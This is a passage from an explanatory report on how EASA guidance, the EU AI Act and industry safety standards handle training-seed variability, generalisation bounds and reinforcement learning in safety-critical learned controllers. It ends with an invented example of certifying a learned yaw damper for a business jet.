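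EASA measures the variance of a selected model by the variance of its error on the training data, which suits an image classifier better than a controller. Block and colleagues found that policies with almost identical errors on recordings can perform very differently in control, so an applicant could report a very small variance and miss the instability. For a controller, the stability analysis has to compare how the policies behave when each one controls the machine.

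### A guarantee that would cover every seed

One objective could, in principle, make the seed irrelevant. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model can do in service than it did on its training data. One of the bounds in the concept paper is

gap < √[(d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the family of models is, and δ is the probability that the bound is wrong. A bound of this type holds for every model in the family at once. It therefore covers whichever model training happens to select, whatever the seed.

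The bound is tight only with a very large amount of data. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, it allows an error rate 23 percentage points above the measured rate. Reducing that gap to one point would take more than a billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models such as neural networks, unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It accepts that developers can instead derive a bound from a large separate test set, which amounts to checking the finished model.

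These bounds also assume independent examples, but each observation a controller receives depends on its previous actions. Copying errors can therefore grow, so even a tight bound on them would not limit how far an aircraft drifts off course.

EASA's rule for test data covers the whole development process. If poor test results lead the developer to change the data or the training settings, the test set may no longer be valid, and the developer may need a new one. This addresses the winner's curse if the developer reports every attempt. EASA has also funded the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) research project, whose page lists a task on verifying the robustness and stability of both algorithms and models.

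### Reinforcement learning and the most critical functions

Issue 02 describes reinforcement learning but leaves the objectives for it to a later update. The objectives for supervised learning don't transfer easily because they assume a data set that developers can inspect before training, while a reinforcement learner generates its data during training. Replacing one data point in a fixed data set has no obvious equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a different action would change all the data that follows.

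EASA released the update as Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of systems that operate with a remote human or no human. The consultation ran until 12 August. In September, EASA still described the document as a proposed issue and reinforcement learning as an emerging technology.

Formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the scope as data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning. The proposal came out almost seven months before EASA's draft guidance on reinforcement learning. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial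 Intelligence Consultation* (2025) calls it the first part of a two-stage proposal, with a three-month consultation. EASA planned the second part for 2026, to apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

Issue 02's restriction on the most dangerous functions is firmer than any of its training objectives. Aviation engineers assign each component a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have only minor effects. EASA will initially accept components trained by supervised learning only at level C or below, and those trained by unsupervised learning only at level D. It also excludes any system that keeps learning in operation.

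In practice EASA goes further than Mania and colleagues did in 2018, because even a method that gives the same good policy on every seed would not qualify at level A or B. EASA's reason is broader than run-to-run variation. The agency has too little operating experience with its own guidance, and for several objectives nobody has yet worked out an acceptable way to comply at these levels.

Guidance can affect an individual project before it becomes law if an authority refers to it. For example, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to EASA's earlier Issue 01 guidance. Special conditions are extra requirements for designs that existing certification rules do not adequately cover.

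A joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE has been preparing an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA listed it as work in progress in 2024 and did not mention it in its September 2026 account of guidance and research, so it is not yet a safe basis for an applicant's plans in Europe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates systems that are fixed before use from systems that continue to learn. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not require any test of seeds or settings.

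### Cars, machinery and the EU AI Act

Standards outside aviation mostly require developers to argue that the finished system is safe, and let them decide how much evidence about training the argument needs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends existing road vehicle safety standards to AI components and covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in service. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but does not prescribe a training method. An assessor could reasonably question a safety case that relies on one lucky training run, but neither standard sets a maximum share of failed runs.

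ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI for machinery and other equipment. It is a technical report, so it provides information and methods instead of requirements. It considers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect against a machine controlled by AI. In the second arrangement, which resembles a backup controller, most of the safety evidence can come from the conventional part.

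Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within the system or its environment. Developers can achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This is what control engineers mean by robustness, since it concerns a system in use. The article does not require developers to show that training with another seed would also have worked.

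Article 15 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A developer who retrains a warehouse robot every three months with an unreliable method might struggle to comply, because a new policy could be much worse than the last. But the developer could still comply by testing every new policy and rejecting the bad ones. The Act separately requires technical documentation that describes the training methods and main design choices, which helps make the training repeatable.

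An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For aircraft, the Act's high-risk requirements apply instead through aviation rules, such as those EASA is now drafting.

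### A learned yaw damper

Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a learned yaw damper for a small business jet. A yaw damper moves the rudder automatically to stop the nose from swinging from side to side. This one can move the rudder by only 3 degrees, and the pilots can switch it off at any time. The manufacturer's safety assessment finds that a failure would be major but not hazardous, which puts the damper at level C. The results below are invented.

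The manufacturer trained the policy with SAC in a simulator, so Issue 02 does not cover it. The manufacturer could train a second network by supervised learning to copy the policy, but the original policy's training would still be in question because it would determine the labels. The second network could also add the copying errors described by Block and colleagues. Suppose instead that EASA agrees to apply the supervised objectives as far as they fit, and records this in a project document. For the overall argument, the manufacturer could adapt the framework in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which sets out an iterative process for building such arguments and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

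The applicant submits the code, the settings, the simulator version and seed 7, which produced the chosen policy. A second run on the same computer gives an identical file, so training is repeatable on that computer.

For the stability analysis, the applicant trains 93 more policies with new seeds. It defines failure in advance as taking more than four seconds to halve a swing at any approved speed and altitude, or leaving the rudder oscillating. One policy fails because it leaves the rudder oscillating at low speed. By the earlier calculation, this result supports a claim that fewer than 5 per cent of runs fail. The applicant then trains another 93 policies with slightly varied settings, and six fail, all with learning rates near the top of the range. The applicant keeps the learning rate well below those values and reports all seven failures.

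The applicant tests the frozen policy with gusts, noisy sensors, ice on the wings and unusual loading, and submits the results. It also converts the policy to run on the flight computer and checks that the converted policy's commands stay within the agreed tolerance of the original's. Because of the failed run in the first group, the test engineers look closely at low speeds, where the policy from seed 7 shows no oscillation.

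EASA might find this a thorough answer to LM-11, but its guidance gives an assessor no basis for deciding whether one failure in 93 is acceptable. Under the guidance, a strict assessor could defend rejecting the training method, while another could defend accepting it because the failed policy will never fly and the applicant has tested the policy that will.

Evidence about the method also does not establish the failure rate of the chosen policy. If the acceptable rate for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, a figure aviation engineers commonly use, the applicant needs about 300,000 hours without a failure for 95 per cent confidence. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time could provide them in less than two weeks, but it would miss any fault it does not model. For example, if wear in the real rudder linkage makes the rudder ignore very small commands and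 the simulator leaves this out, the chosen policy and all the others may keep swinging the nose slightly from side to side on the aircraft. More training runs in the same simulator would strengthen the false impression that the damper works.

Flight data can help with this, depending on how the applicant collects them. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's new draft, describes a provision for "shadow operations", in which developers gather real-world data before relying on a system. The learned damper could calculate rudder commands during ordinary flights while the existing damper moves the rudder. That would expose the policy to real sensors and weather, but not to the effects of a worn linkage on its own commands, which would never reach the rudder. The data would cover only the small swings that the existing damper allows, much as the data for a policy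 copied from an expert cover only the states the expert visited. To test how the policy handles the consequences of its own actions, the applicant has to let it move the rudder in flight tests, with its authority limited and a pilot ready to switch it off.
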